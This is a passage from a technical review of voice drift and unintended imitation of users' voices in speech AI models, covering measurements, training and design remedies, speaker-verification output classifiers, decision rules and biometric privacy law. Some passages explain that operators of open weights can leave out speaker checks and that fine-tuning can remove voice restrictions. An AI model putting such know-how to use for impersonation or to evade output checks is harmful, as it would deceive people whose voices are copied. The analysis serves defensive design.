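All of these scores compare the model with itself. They come without a score for two different speakers measured the same way, so it is hard to say whether PersonaPlex's 0.327 is typical of a different speaker or of a damaged recording of the same one. A listener might be able to tell which for a given clip, but Kim and colleagues report no listening test for voices, and their human raters judged only the content, from transcripts.

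The larger gap is the missing comparison with the user, so the study provides no count of imitations, not even a rough one.

Filling this gap would require little new work. The simulated user spoke with the same synthetic voice in every conversation, and the researchers recorded the model's audio on a separate channel, so one reference embedding of the user's voice would be enough to rescore all of the model's output. This could yield the first measurement of gradual imitation. PersonaPlex is the best candidate because its voice changed while many of its words were still clear.

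### Drift without a user

A voice can also drift when the component that speaks receives no user audio. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (Balam, Bartley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open full-duplex model from Nvidia with a separate speech decoder. The rest of the model processes the user's audio and generates the answer as text, with markers for when to start and stop speaking. The decoder turns this stream into audio, using a three-second voice prompt to set the voice. Its own earlier speech stays in its context because it runs continuously during the conversation, whereas an ordinary synthesizer starts afresh with each answer.

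They tested the decoder on its own over four consecutive turns and measured the similarity of its speech to the target speaker. For speakers absent from its training data, whose recordings came from the speech corpus LibriTTS, the average fell from 0.757 in the first turn to 0.685 in the fourth. For speakers it had heard in training, it fell only from 0.785 to 0.778. (Real recordings of the unseen speakers scored 0.830 on the same measure, so the decoder was some way off from the start.)

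The drop for unseen voices was about ten times as large, 0.072 against 0.007. Intelligibility hardly changed. The word error rate for unseen speakers went from 2.0% to 2.2%, and an automatic estimate of sound quality stayed at 4.38. The voice therefore changed even though the speech remained good. This rules out the main objection to the ten-minute results, that the similarity score may fall only because the speech itself gets worse.

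Balam and colleagues conclude that the drift comes mainly from cloning an unfamiliar voice from a sample, rather than from a general weakness in continuous decoding. The contrast between the two groups supports this, although they consist of different people and recordings. The test also covers only four turns of unstated duration, so readers cannot convert the loss into a rate per minute or tell whether it levels off.

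In Nvidia's decoder, familiar voices were much more stable than unfamiliar ones. Whether post-training on a few approved voices gives them a similar advantage in GPT-4o, over a voice that appears only in the conversation, is still an open question. If it does, the preset voices should stay stable over a few turns, while an accidental copy of a user's voice might drift after a while. Both predictions are guesses, because they are based on one system and GPT-4o has a different design.

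This drift can't have been imitation of a user, because the test had no user. Even in the full system, the decoder works from text, control markers and its voice prompt. A falling similarity score is weak evidence of imitation in any model, because the score can also fall when imitation is impossible.

### Voices from the training data

In the remaining case, the fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni mentioned earlier, it is fairly clear which voice the model changed to. The change came after Chen had taught the model new voices. For the original model, he measured similarity to the preset voice Aiden at 0.994 for spoken questions and 0.993 for typed ones.

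He used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. He trained on about 23 minutes of read sentences from each of two people, a Chinese speaker (SSB0033) and an English speaker (p239). He then asked the model 20 questions in each language, both typed and spoken. The answers had the right voice for typed questions and for spoken Chinese ones. For spoken English questions, the English voice's similarity to its answers to typed questions fell from 0.995 to 0.81. It fell to 0.74 when he selected the voice through the old Aiden identifier, which the training had also changed.

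The voice in the drifted answers had a similarity of 0.97 to that of SSB0033, the Chinese speaker. So a user who asked a spoken question in English could get an English answer in the voice of someone from the Chinese recordings.

Chen's explanation is that the model had tied the voice to the language of the prompt more than to the speaker identifier. In training, every Chinese sentence had one voice and every English sentence had another, so the model could predict the voice from the language without relying on the identifier. The training prompts were also all requests to read a sentence aloud, so the added weights had not been trained on spoken questions.

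The voice may have drifted towards the asker rather than towards SSB0033. Chen produced the spoken questions with a preset voice that he doesn't name. If it was Chelsie, another of the model's preset voices, drift towards either voice would have looked much the same, because the embedding network barely distinguishes Chelsie from SSB0033. His later experiments make drift towards the asker less likely. In one of them, both female English voices drifted on spoken questions and both male ones did not, whereas an asker's voice might be expected to affect all four. Comparing the answers directly with the voice of the questions would have been a better test.

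#### What repaired it

In these later experiments, Chen varied the number of speakers and trained each version three times. He now compared the answers with each speaker's own recordings. Real recordings of one person score between 0.953 and 0.970 on this scale, so scores in the 0.80s are a serious departure. The ten-minute conversations were scored with a different embedding network, and there 0.80 would be a high score.

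With one speaker per language, the drift returned every time, and 59 of 60 spoken English answers were closest to SSB0033. Training two or four times as long didn't help, and the longest training also made the words less accurate. Using two female and two male speakers for each language, with 400 training steps per speaker, did work. The English voices then scored 0.983 on spoken questions and 0.989 on typed ones, with no increase in word errors.

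When each of the same eight speakers had only 200 training steps, both female English voices again drifted to a female Chinese voice, and p239 scored 0.804. The number of speakers and the amount of training for each therefore both matter. The male voices did not drift, but it is unclear why, because the male and female speakers also started from different preset voices.

Adding spoken questions to the training data was a less reliable fix. With one female and one male speaker per language, only the female English voice drifted, to 0.864. When half of the training samples included a spoken question in the same language, that voice recovered to 0.988. But with a single speaker per language, the same addition made the problem worse, and the English voice also began to drift on typed questions (0.896) and when reading aloud (0.885).

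A company that gives an open speech model its own brand voice could easily produce the original fault without noticing. The fault did not appear with typed questions or read sentences, which are the most convenient test inputs, so testing has to include spoken questions in every language the product supports.

#### Recordings that come back whole

A model may also reproduce a training speaker's voice along with their words. Défossez and colleagues note that a speech model can repeat a recording's pitch and tone, or even its background music. They found the most frequent audio segment in Moshi's training data that was long enough to test, which lasted 16 seconds, and counted how often different versions of the model generated it exactly.

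An early version, trained on the raw data, reproduced the segment without a prompt in 0.13% to 0.19% of attempts at the usual sampling temperatures. Given the first three seconds, it produced the rest in 98.4% of attempts at a temperature of 0.8. After frequent duplicates were removed from the training data, the model produced no exact copy in tests, even with the three-second prompt. The version fine-tuned for conversation also produced none in 1,000 attempts, though the paper warns that someone could undo the fine-tuning.

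The test counts only exact repetitions of the most frequent recording and would miss new words in the same person's voice, so these figures are not an upper limit on how often Moshi speaks in a training speaker's voice. They do suggest that if a recording is repeated often enough in the training data, a few seconds of it could lead the model to reproduce that speaker's voice almost every time.

### Evidence of drift and evidence of imitation

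Drift has occurred in several models under quite different conditions. The public evidence on imitation of the user consists of OpenAI's reports and Moshi's 133 segments (last column).

| Source and model | Reference voices | Evidence of drift | Evidence of imitation of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | None published; listeners judge by ear | "Rare instances" and one clip, without a rate | The clip, in which the voice after "No!" resembles the tester's |
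| Défossez and colleagues, Moshi | Its own first segment and its partner's | No worsening between 20 and 45 seconds | 133 of 10,382 segments (1.3%) closer to the partner, without a control for chance |
| Kim and colleagues, four models | The model's own first minute | Losses from 0.04 (MiniCPM-o 4.5) to 0.58 (Raon-SpeechChat), the largest with broken speech | Not measured |
| Balam and colleagues, speech decoder of NemotronLabs VoiceChat | The target speaker | 0.757 to 0.685 over four turns for unseen voices; 0.785 to 0.778 for seen ones | Impossible in this test, which had no user |
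| Chen, Qwen3-Omni | The voice's own typed-question answers and the training speakers | None in the original model; 0.995 to 0.81 on spoken English questions after fine-tuning | Not measured directly; the new voice matched a training speaker at 0.97 |

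## How do training and design hold a model to its voice?

Developers of end-to-end models mostly rely on training, which makes the assigned voice far more likely than any other. They can also design the system to keep the user's voice from reaching the part that generates speech, or to keep the voice prompt in the context for the whole conversation.

### Training on the assigned voice

OpenAI's first measure is the post-training described earlier, in which every ideal answer uses the voice sampled in the system message. The samples come from the preset voices that the company created with voice actors.

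How well this works depends on how much the users' voices vary in the examples. If they vary widely and the voice of the answer never follows them, the model gains nothing by copying the user. If the users all sounded like the preset, the examples couldn't teach the model which of the two voices to follow. Chen's fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni had a similar problem because voice and language always changed together in the training data, and the model tied one to the other. OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o with a diverse set of input voices, though its stated aim was equal performance for all speakers. It then compared GPT-4o's answers to 27 human voices with those to preset voices, but scored only the words.

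Training of this kind can't bring the probability of a wrong voice to zero. At each step the model gives every code $k$ in a codebook a score $z_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If $c$ is the correct code, the usual training loss is $-\log p_c$, and its slope with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_k}=p_k-[k=c]$$

where $[k=c]$ is 1 for the correct code and 0 for all others. Training lowers the score of a wrong code in proportion to the probability that the code still has, so the correction shrinks as the error becomes rarer. In a simplified model with just two voices, whose scores training adjusts directly, the probability of the wrong voice eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. Making the error ten times rarer then takes ten times as much training. A real network won't follow this rule exactly, but it too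 only approaches zero.

Gaps in the examples probably matter more. Training on clear questions does little to prepare a model for a context that ends in a cough or half a second of road noise, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its post-training audio included such messages. Ideal answers also contain no slips, so the model gets no practice returning to the preset voice after a few frames in the user's voice. A developer could train on answers that start in the wrong voice and then recover, leaving the slip out of the loss so that it isn't rewarded. OpenAI doesn't describe doing this, and it acknowledges that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model". It gives no rates from before and after post-training, so the effect of that training is unknown.

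The full-duplex models that replaced Advanced Voice Mode in July 2026, GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, may keep to their voices better. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that red teamers tested them without system-level safeguards, and at first without safety training. The models' behavior was "policy-compliant by default" in several areas, including voice cloning and impersonation. This is encouraging, but OpenAI publishes no counts, and the finding may concern only requests to imitate someone. The report doesn't mention unintended imitation.

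#### What PersonaPlex learned from voice prompts

In *PersonaPlex*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) published figures on how training affects a model's voice. They fine-tuned Moshi, which has a fixed voice, on 2,250 hours of synthetic conversations. Each conversation opens with a voice prompt on the model's audio stream, followed by a text describing the model's role. During this opening, the user's stream carries a constant 440 Hz tone. The model's side of the conversation then continues in the voice of the prompt.

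Roy and colleagues measured the similarity between the voice prompt and the generated speech, which was 0.10 for Moshi and 0.57 for PersonaPlex. A quarter of the training data was enough to reach 0.54. Three other models with fixed voices scored between 0.00 and 0.07, which is roughly how an unrelated voice scores. A speech model can therefore quickly learn to follow a voice sample, with training much like OpenAI's. But the researchers did not compare the output with the user's voice, so the result doesn't show how well PersonaPlex resists copying it.

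### Restricting the voice by construction

A developer can't stop a model from imitating the user's voice by blocking a few audio tokens, because different voices share the same codebooks. The developer can instead restrict the inputs that set the voice. Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026), in *F-Actor*, describe a small open full-duplex model that takes its voice from a speaker embedding. They computed the embeddings from five-second clips of 52 synthetic speakers, and used only these speakers in training and testing. A learned layer converts the embedding into a form the language model can read, and the result goes at the start of the context, along with written instructions for the conversation.

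In one test, two copies of the model talked to each other, each with its own speaker embedding and instructions. The generated speech had a similarity of 0.54 to the requested speaker. An otherwise identical version without speaker embeddings scored 0.36, about the same as the 0.35 obtained by swapping the two speakers' embeddings. The original recordings scored 0.62, so the embeddings closed most of the gap between the version without them and the recordings.

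The embedding had much less effect on how stable the voice was. The distance between a speaker's first and last segments (1 minus their similarity) was 0.61 with the embedding and 0.64 without it. It was 0.62 for the recordings and 0.75 for two different speakers. Because this range is so narrow, moderate drift would be hard to see.

Users of F-Actor can request only the 52 voices in its closed set, and Züfle and colleagues write that this prevents cloning and impersonation. That is true of the intended use, but the restriction does not apply to the model's output. The user's speech still enters F-Actor as audio tokens with all their acoustic detail, and the model's own tokens can represent voices outside the set. Unintended imitation therefore remains possible in principle, although a model that has produced only 52 voices in training may be bad at it. The language model also does not check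 that an embedding belongs to the set, so someone who runs it could insert another person's embedding. Nobody appears to have tested what would happen.

Training a model to predict only its own speech might also reduce imitation. Most versions of F-Actor learn to predict the user's tokens as well as their own, which gives them practice in continuing the user's voice. A version trained to predict only its own tokens reached the same speaker similarity of 0.54, though it kept somewhat less closely to the assigned story (2.46 instead of 2.78 on a five-point scale). The paper did not test whether this change reduces imitation.

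#### Separate synthesizers

A cascaded system with fixed voices gives a much stronger guarantee against imitating the user, because its synthesizer has no sample of the user's voice to copy. The system can still use the wrong built-in voice, and a user may happen to sound like one of the built-in voices.

The guarantee depends on what passes between the components. Developers of cascades often want the answer to suit the user's mood, and a text label such as "sounds upset" can convey the mood without the timbre of the user's voice. Roy and colleagues mention a commercial product from HumeAI that adds expressive information to the text in this way. If a developer passes along hidden states or a recording instead, they may also carry the user's identity.

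According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), GPT-Live-1 can pass difficult questions to a separate text model, but a single model still handles both listening and speaking. The user's voice therefore reaches the model that produces the spoken answer, as it did in GPT-4o.

#### What the restrictions cost

Fixing the voice with a speaker embedding makes speech only slightly worse. With the embedding, F-Actor's speech scored 3.40 on an automatic five-point estimate of naturalness and had a word error rate of 8.4%, compared with 3.47 and 7.2% without it. F-Actor can't yet process live speech continuously, but only because its codec has to encode the user's audio in chunks.

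Separating listening from speaking has greater drawbacks, because cascades lose the user's tone of voice and add delay. Roy and colleagues measured how long several models took to respond after the user finished speaking. PersonaPlex took 0.07 seconds and Moshi 0.27, while Freeze-Omni, which adds speech components to an unchanged text model, took 0.95. Moshi also has a fixed voice, so a fixed voice doesn't explain Freeze-Omni's longer delay.

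The loss of expressiveness is harder to show. Human listeners rated the naturalness of conversations at 3.90 out of 5 for PersonaPlex, 3.51 for Freeze-Omni and 3.11 for Moshi. Nvidia, which makes PersonaPlex, ran the comparison, and none of the models was a plain cascade. Evidently, a well-made system with separate parts can sound more natural than an end-to-end one. For a booking line or a bank, the protection may well be worth half a second's delay.

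### Keeping the voice in long sessions

Kim and colleagues developed two remedies for the voice drift they measured in ten-minute conversations. The first, self-distillation, uses a model's own behaviour in short sessions as the training target for long ones. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, holds a conversation in five segments of 90 to 150 seconds. It starts each segment afresh, with its usual prompt and a written summary of the conversation so far, so it never reaches the length at which it would break down. The researchers then join the segments into one conversation of about ten minutes.

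A second copy, the student, goes through the joined conversation without restarts or summaries. Training adjusts a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the main network's size, to bring the student's predictions closer to the teacher's. The loss has three equally weighted parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{control}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}$$

The first two measure how far the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's, for the words of the answer and for decisions such as when to start speaking. The third compares the hidden states $\mathbf{h}$ that each copy passes to its audio decoder:

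$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}=\text{average of }\frac{\lVert\mathbf{h}_{\text{student}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{teacher}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_{\text{teacher}}\rVert^2}$$

This third part matters for the voice because the text predictions contain little information about how the speech should sound. When Kim and colleagues left it out for PersonaPlex, similarity in the last two minutes of a 20-minute conversation fell from 0.579 to 0.418.

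The student can also learn the teacher's faults. The researchers discarded segments in which the teacher failed to answer, repeated itself at length or went on too long, but they did not screen for changes of voice. They measured the teacher's voice across the joined conversations. For PersonaPlex, average speaker similarity fell from 0.729 at the start to 0.604 in minutes 8 to 10, a much smaller decline than the original model's. A single slip into the user's voice would not show up in these averages, and the student could learn it. The researchers could easily have rejected segments with low speaker similarity as well.

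The second remedy is a two-resolution context, in which PersonaPlex keeps only the last 9.6 seconds in full instead of the last four minutes. It replaces every 12 earlier frames, or 0.96 seconds, with a single learned summary. It also permanently keeps the text prompt, the voice prompt and the first frame of the conversation. After 20 minutes, the context holds 120 full frames and about 1,240 summaries besides the prompts, instead of all 15,000 frames.

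#### Results for PersonaPlex

With both remedies, PersonaPlex's average similarity to its own first minute was 0.587 in the twentieth minute, and 80 of the 90 conversations had enough speech to score. With self-distillation alone it was 0.177, based on only ten conversations. Most of the others had ended early because the model stopped answering. The self-distilled model's word error rate in the last two minutes was 98.3%, so the low similarity comes largely from speech that had broken down. Self-distillation alone helped during the first ten minutes, the length of the training conversations, but not after that.

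Kim and colleagues also tested versions that simply drop old audio. The table gives two-minute averages, so its figure for both remedies differs slightly from the figure for the twentieth minute.

| Version of PersonaPlex | What it keeps | Minutes 8–10 | Minutes 18–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Last four minutes | 0.337 | Not tested |
| Self-distillation alone | As in the original | 0.531 | 0.158 |
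| Both remedies | Prompts, recent speech and summaries | 0.617 | 0.579 |
| No training | First four positions and recent speech | 0.488 | 0.475 |
| No training | Prompts and recent speech | 0.648 | 0.642 |
| Trained with both remedies, summaries hidden in the test | Prompts and recent speech | 0.683 | 0.681 |

Most of the benefit to the voice comes from keeping the voice prompt and dropping old audio, which needs no training. The summaries make the voice slightly worse, since hiding them raised late similarity from 0.579 to 0.681.

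The untrained versions also help separate the two explanations for PersonaPlex's drift, losing the voice prompt and losing the first stored entry. One version kept the first four positions, about a third of a second, which preserved that entry but almost none of the voice prompt. Its similarity at minutes 8 to 10 was 0.488, compared with 0.648 for a version that kept the whole voice prompt. Losing the voice prompt therefore very likely contributes to the drift, although the second version also kept the text prompt and the first frame of the conversation, which may explain some of the difference.

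The summaries help with memory instead. Kim and colleagues told each model a fact and asked about it later. After five minutes of silence, the original PersonaPlex answered correctly in none of 100 cases, while the version with summaries did so in 14. But recall got worse in some models. MiniCPM-o 4.5 answered correctly about 86 facts in its original form and only 57 with the two-resolution context.

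The effect on speed also depends on the model. At ten minutes, the change increased the time that PersonaPlex's main network needed per frame from 27 milliseconds to about 36, still well within the 80 milliseconds that a frame lasts. At 20 minutes, it reduced the time for Raon-SpeechChat, which otherwise keeps its whole context, from 105 milliseconds to 34. Without the change, Raon-SpeechChat would by then have been too slow for live conversation on the graphics card the researchers used.

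The two remedies together also worked when GPT-Live-1 played a user who interrupts. With both, PersonaPlex scored 0.537 in the last two minutes of 20-minute conversations, whereas the original model had already fallen to 0.224 by minutes 8 to 10. There were only 30 conversations per condition, but a user who interrupts makes the test more realistic than one who always waits.

All of these scores compare the model with its own first minute, so they don't show whether the remedies prevent imitation of the user. A permanent voice prompt should help, since it keeps a sample of the right voice in the context. Dropping old audio removes earlier samples of the user's voice, but the 9.6 seconds of recent speech that remain are still far more than the three seconds cloning systems need. The remedies also can't be expected to help with a sudden imitation in the first minute, when the context still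 contains everything.

### When customers choose the voice

PersonaPlex accepts any voice prompt. Roy and colleagues reserved 2,630 voice samples to test how well it copies a speaker, and they present this ability as an advantage over models with fixed voices. Nvidia later released an improved version with a speaker similarity score of 0.65. PersonaPlex's synthetic training conversations use artificial voices for privacy, although Nvidia also added 1,217 hours of real telephone conversations. Artificial voices protect people who might otherwise have appeared in the training data, but not someone whose recording a user later supplies as a voice prompt.

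Companies that run the model on their own servers can decide who gets this ability. In September 2026, OpenAI offered developers a wider range of preset voices for GPT-Live-1, across accents, dialects and languages. Developers who want a custom voice have to ask the sales department whether they are eligible and how to request one. OpenAI doesn't state in the announcement what proof of the speaker's consent it requires. When Roy and colleagues tested Google's Gemini, it let developers describe a role but offered only fixed voices.

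A provider could get fairly simple proof of consent by asking the speaker to read out a newly generated sentence of agreement, then using speaker verification to compare that recording with the voice sample. But someone with a cloning program could fake this recording, so a careful provider would also want a live call or a signed contract. Sales staff can arrange that for a few hundred companies, but hardly for millions of individual users.

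Custom voices also change what counts as a wrong voice. A developer with a few presets can train on all of them and keep one approved list for everybody. When each customer has its own voice, an airline's voice is wrong for a bank's assistant, even though the provider has approved both. Any check therefore has to compare the output with the voice assigned to that session, and the provider has to store a reference for every customer. Telling voices apart also becomes harder when a new one sounds much like an existing one.

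Custom voices may be harder for the model itself to keep. Post-training can't cover every customer's voice, so the model has to copy a new one from a sample or receive extra training on it. In the NemotronLabs VoiceChat test, voices absent from the training data lost about ten times as much similarity over four turns as voices included in it. If GPT-Live-1 behaves similarly, its custom voices will drift more than its presets. OpenAI has published no figures on this.

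According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), supported audio from these models has also carried a SynthID watermark since 31 July 2026. The watermark is a hidden signal that software can detect, and OpenAI offers a public tool for checking audio files. It doesn't stop the model from using the wrong voice, but after an accidental imitation it could help someone show that a recording of "their" voice came from a machine, provided the signal survives in the copy that other people hear.

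### Models that anyone can run

Roy and colleagues have released the weights of their models, as have Züfle and colleagues, and Moshi's weights are also public. A check on the speaker's identity, such as OpenAI's output classifier, is a separate program from the model. Anyone who runs a model with public weights controls the software around it and can leave the check out. The developer cannot notice or prevent this.

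Restrictions inside the weights last longer, but fine-tuning can remove them. Moshi came with a fixed voice, and Nvidia trained it for six hours on eight graphics processors to make PersonaPlex, which copies voices from samples. Nvidia had a legitimate purpose, but a fraudster could do the same at a cost a small group could afford.

A fraudster would have little reason to take the trouble, however, because some speech synthesizers already clone voices from samples. Roy and colleagues used two of them, Dia and Chatterbox, to produce their training conversations. For deliberate impersonation, an unprotected conversational model mainly adds the ability to hold a live conversation in the stolen voice. Operators usually don't want accidental imitation, though, so a company that builds a product on open weights has good reason to add a speaker check. It has to build or install the check itself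 and choose the threshold for its own voices.

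## How does a classifier check the speaker while audio is being generated?

OpenAI describes GPT-4o's speaker check in only a few sentences. The company built a "standalone output classifier" to detect when the output uses a voice outside an approved list. The classifier checks the audio while GPT-4o is still generating it. If the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset voice, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation.

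The system card does not disclose the classifier's architecture, how many seconds of audio it uses for each decision, or the score at which it blocks. OpenAI also runs a moderation model over transcripts of GPT-4o's speech, but a transcript doesn't capture how the voice sounds, so this model can't check the speaker.

OpenAI has published even less about this kind of check in its later products. *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) announces a speech model for developers. It mentions preset voices as a protection against impersonation, and classifiers that can halt a session over harmful content, but no check on the speaker. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*, the system around the GPT-Live models can steer the model towards a safer response, show a safety message or end the conversation when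 it detects potentially unsafe output. The article doesn't say whether a wrong voice counts as unsafe, so it is unclear whether the 2024 classifier is still in use.

The steps below are inferred from published speaker verification methods and may differ from what OpenAI's software does. A typical system finds the speech in the audio, cuts it into short windows and computes a speaker embedding for each one. It compares each embedding with a stored reference for the chosen preset, combines the similarity scores over time, and either lets the audio continue or stops it.

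OpenAI may use a different method, such as a network that takes in the audio and outputs a probability for each preset and one for "any other voice", without comparing embeddings. Such a network would probably need retraining for every new preset, while an embedding system only has to store another reference.

### From audio to a score

Gautam (2026) studied a closely related problem in *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents*. A voice agent on the telephone has less than a second to tell whether the caller or a bystander is speaking. The pipeline first finds speech with Silero VAD, a voice activity detector, which ends a segment after 300 milliseconds of silence. A classifier checking a speech model's output needs this step too, because the embedding of a pause could look like a wrong voice. Finding speech is easier in a model's output than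 on a phone call, since the audio comes straight from the model, without television or traffic in the background. But speech models can also produce laughter and sound effects, which a detector may mistake for speech.

The system's designers then have to choose a window length, and speaker verification is less accurate on shorter clips. Researchers usually report its accuracy as an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects the right speaker as often as it accepts a wrong one. In *DAME* (2026), a standard network had an equal error rate of 1.0% on full-length recordings and 4.3% when it compared one second of speech with a five-second reference. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) reports a much steeper increase for another system, from 2.4% with three seconds of speech to 18.4% with one. Retraining on short clips lowered the one-second figure to 10.3%,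 and a component that fills in missing detail from a stored archive of vectors lowered it to 8.3%.

Gautam's best network had an equal error rate of 28.7% on telephone speech of less than a second. The rate would probably be lower for an output check, because model output is cleaner than telephone audio, but the result is still a good reason not to trust very short windows. Two seconds is a plausible choice, and a developer should then train the network on clips of about that length. *PhiNet* (2026) found that a model trained on five-second samples did noticeably worse on two-second tests, where training on two-second samples gave the best result.

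Windows can overlap so that the system doesn't wait two seconds for each new score. *TristouNet* (2016), a paper on detecting when the speaker changes, used two-second windows and moved them forward in steps of 100 milliseconds. This gives ten scores a second, but neighbouring windows share 95% of their audio, so each new score adds little evidence. Some researchers now want to avoid long windows. *FineSpeaker* (2026) tests speaker verification on single frames of a network's output as well as on short clips and whole utterances.

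The reference recording for a preset voice can be much longer than a window. Burke, Raj and Kinahan (2026), in *Target Speaker Identification*, built a system for hearing aids that picks out one chosen speaker from a stream of conversation. They tested references of 13 to 123 seconds and found that accuracy improved with length up to about one minute, then levelled off. A developer can easily collect a minute of each preset voice.

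The best reference is probably a sample of the speech model's own output in the preset voice, checked by a listener, rather than the voice actor's recording. PersonaPlex's speech was more similar to its own opening minute (0.73) than to its voice prompt (0.57), though different teams measured the two figures under different conditions. Still, a reference from the model's output should make correct speech score further above the threshold and leave more room to detect a wrong voice.

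No threshold suits every system, because each embedding network has its own similarity scale. Among the four types of network that did reasonably well on Gautam's live calls or benchmark, the right threshold depended on the network and even on its training data. CAM++ reached its equal error rate at a similarity of 0.28 in one version and 0.40 in another. Burke and colleagues used similarities of 0.25 and 0.30. *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025), a tool for producing synthetic training conversations, flags a voice when its similarity falls below 0.9. A developer therefore has to test the chosen network on the preset voices and many others before setting a threshold.

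*SpeechDialogueFactory* also compares each utterance with the previous one instead of with a fixed reference. This is a reasonable way to find sudden changes in a dataset, but it would be a poor output check because a voice could drift a long way through small changes that each pass the comparison.

### Three decision rules

A developer also has to decide what counts as the right voice. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the embedding of the current window, $\mathbf{p}$ the reference for the chosen preset, $\mathbf{p}_1,\dots,\mathbf{p}_n$ the references for all approved voices, and $\mathbf{u}$ a reference made from the user's speech. The preset rule accepts the window if it is similar enough to the chosen preset:

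$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{p})\ge\theta$$

The approved-list rule accepts any voice the developer has approved:

$$\max_i\,\text{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{p}_i)\ge\theta$$

The user comparison accepts the window if it is closer to the preset than to the user by at least a margin $\delta$:

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{p})-\text{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})\ge\delta$$

The table applies the three rules to illustrative scores, with $\theta=0.5$ and $\delta=0$.

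| Voice in the output | Similarity to preset | Highest similarity to an approved voice | Similarity to user | Preset rule | Approved-list rule | User comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen preset | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Another preset | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.10 | Stop | Accept | Accept |
| The user | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| A user who sounds like the preset | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Accept | Accept | Stop |
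| A speaker from the training data | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Stop | Stop | Accept |

The preset rule catches the widest range of errors. It doesn't depend on identifying the voice that replaced the preset, so it works equally well against the user, a passenger and someone from the training data. However, it can miss the voice of a user who sounds like the preset. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would catch that user in the table, but it would also reject more correct speech.

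The approved-list rule is useful if the developer only cares that the voice belongs to someone who agreed to its use. But each voice added to the list weakens the rule, because a stranger's voice may resemble it. For illustration, if each reference voice independently matched 1% of strangers, a list of ten would accept $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, of them. Ten is a realistic number, since OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime conversations* lists ten built-in voices.

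OpenAI's description of its classifier contains both of these rules. The phrase "approved list" suggests the second, but blocking any speaker who doesn't match "the chosen preset voice" requires the first. The first rule fits the rest of the system card better, because OpenAI counted clips of its other preset voices as deviations in its tests, and a footnote says that the model should produce audio only in the system voice. The first rule would also be simple to apply in the developer product, where one reference is enough for each session because the voice can't change once the model has spoken.

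The user comparison tests for imitation directly. Défossez and colleagues used it, with a margin of zero, to count how often Moshi's voice was closer to its partner's. Both in that count and as a live control, it can miss a switch to a third voice. It would work best alongside the preset rule, for users whose voices resemble the preset. But for these users even correct speech scores close to the margin, so they would also get more false alarms.

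The system also needs enough of the user's speech to make a comparison. Gautam builds the caller's reference from the first 15 seconds of each call. In an assistant conversation, the user may take several turns to speak for that long, and until then the comparison would be unavailable or unreliable. The short, nearly inaudible messages that OpenAI found to be correlated with some imitations would add almost nothing to the reference.

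Updating the user's reference during the conversation would help, but it can contaminate the reference with someone else's speech. *Overlap-aware low-latency online speaker diarization based on end-to-end local segmentation* (2021) describes a system that keeps a vector for each speaker and updates it only if the new stretch of speech is long enough, because embeddings from less speech are too noisy. Raising the similarity required for an update reduced wrong authorizations in *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026), which studies voice agents that remember several users. There were 115 at a threshold of 0.50, 32 at 0.54, and none at 0.58.

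#### The user's voice as biometric data

A reference for the user's voice is a voice template, which privacy law may treat as biometric data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

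A developer could argue that it isn't identifying anyone, because it can keep its model from sounding like the user without knowing the user's name or having a database of other people. A regulator could reply that the check works by confirming whether a clip matches one particular person. Both readings seem reasonable, so a cautious developer would ask for explicit consent.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is stricter in one respect, because a company's duties don't depend on whether it wants to identify the speaker. The Act names voiceprints as biometric identifiers. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The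 Act doesn't define "voiceprint", so a court might have to decide whether the word covers a vector held in a server's memory for ten minutes.

Deleting the template after each conversation would reduce the risk to users but may not remove the need for consent, because the Illinois duties begin when the voice data is collected. Consent is also hard to get from a passenger, or from a child in the room, whose voice ends up in the template.

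The preset rule avoids most of these problems because it stores references only for the developer's own voices, and the voice actors can consent by contract. If the model imitates a user, the check will briefly compute an embedding that resembles that user's, but the developer doesn't need to keep it or link it to an account. These advantages are a good reason to start with the preset rule and add the user comparison only if testing shows that the preset rule misses too many imitations.

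### Many checks in one conversation

A conversation gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly rejects 0.1% of correct windows, and that the system stops at the first rejection. If the model speaks for 600 windows, which is 20 minutes of speech at two seconds each, and errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{600}\approx0.45$$

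A classifier that accepts 99.9% of correct windows would thus stop 45% of correct conversations. To keep that share below 1%, it could reject no more than about one correct window in 60,000. The share rises in longer sessions, and OpenAI's guide allows up to 60 minutes. If the model spoke for half of that time, a classifier that rejects 0.1% of correct windows would stop 59% of correct sessions.

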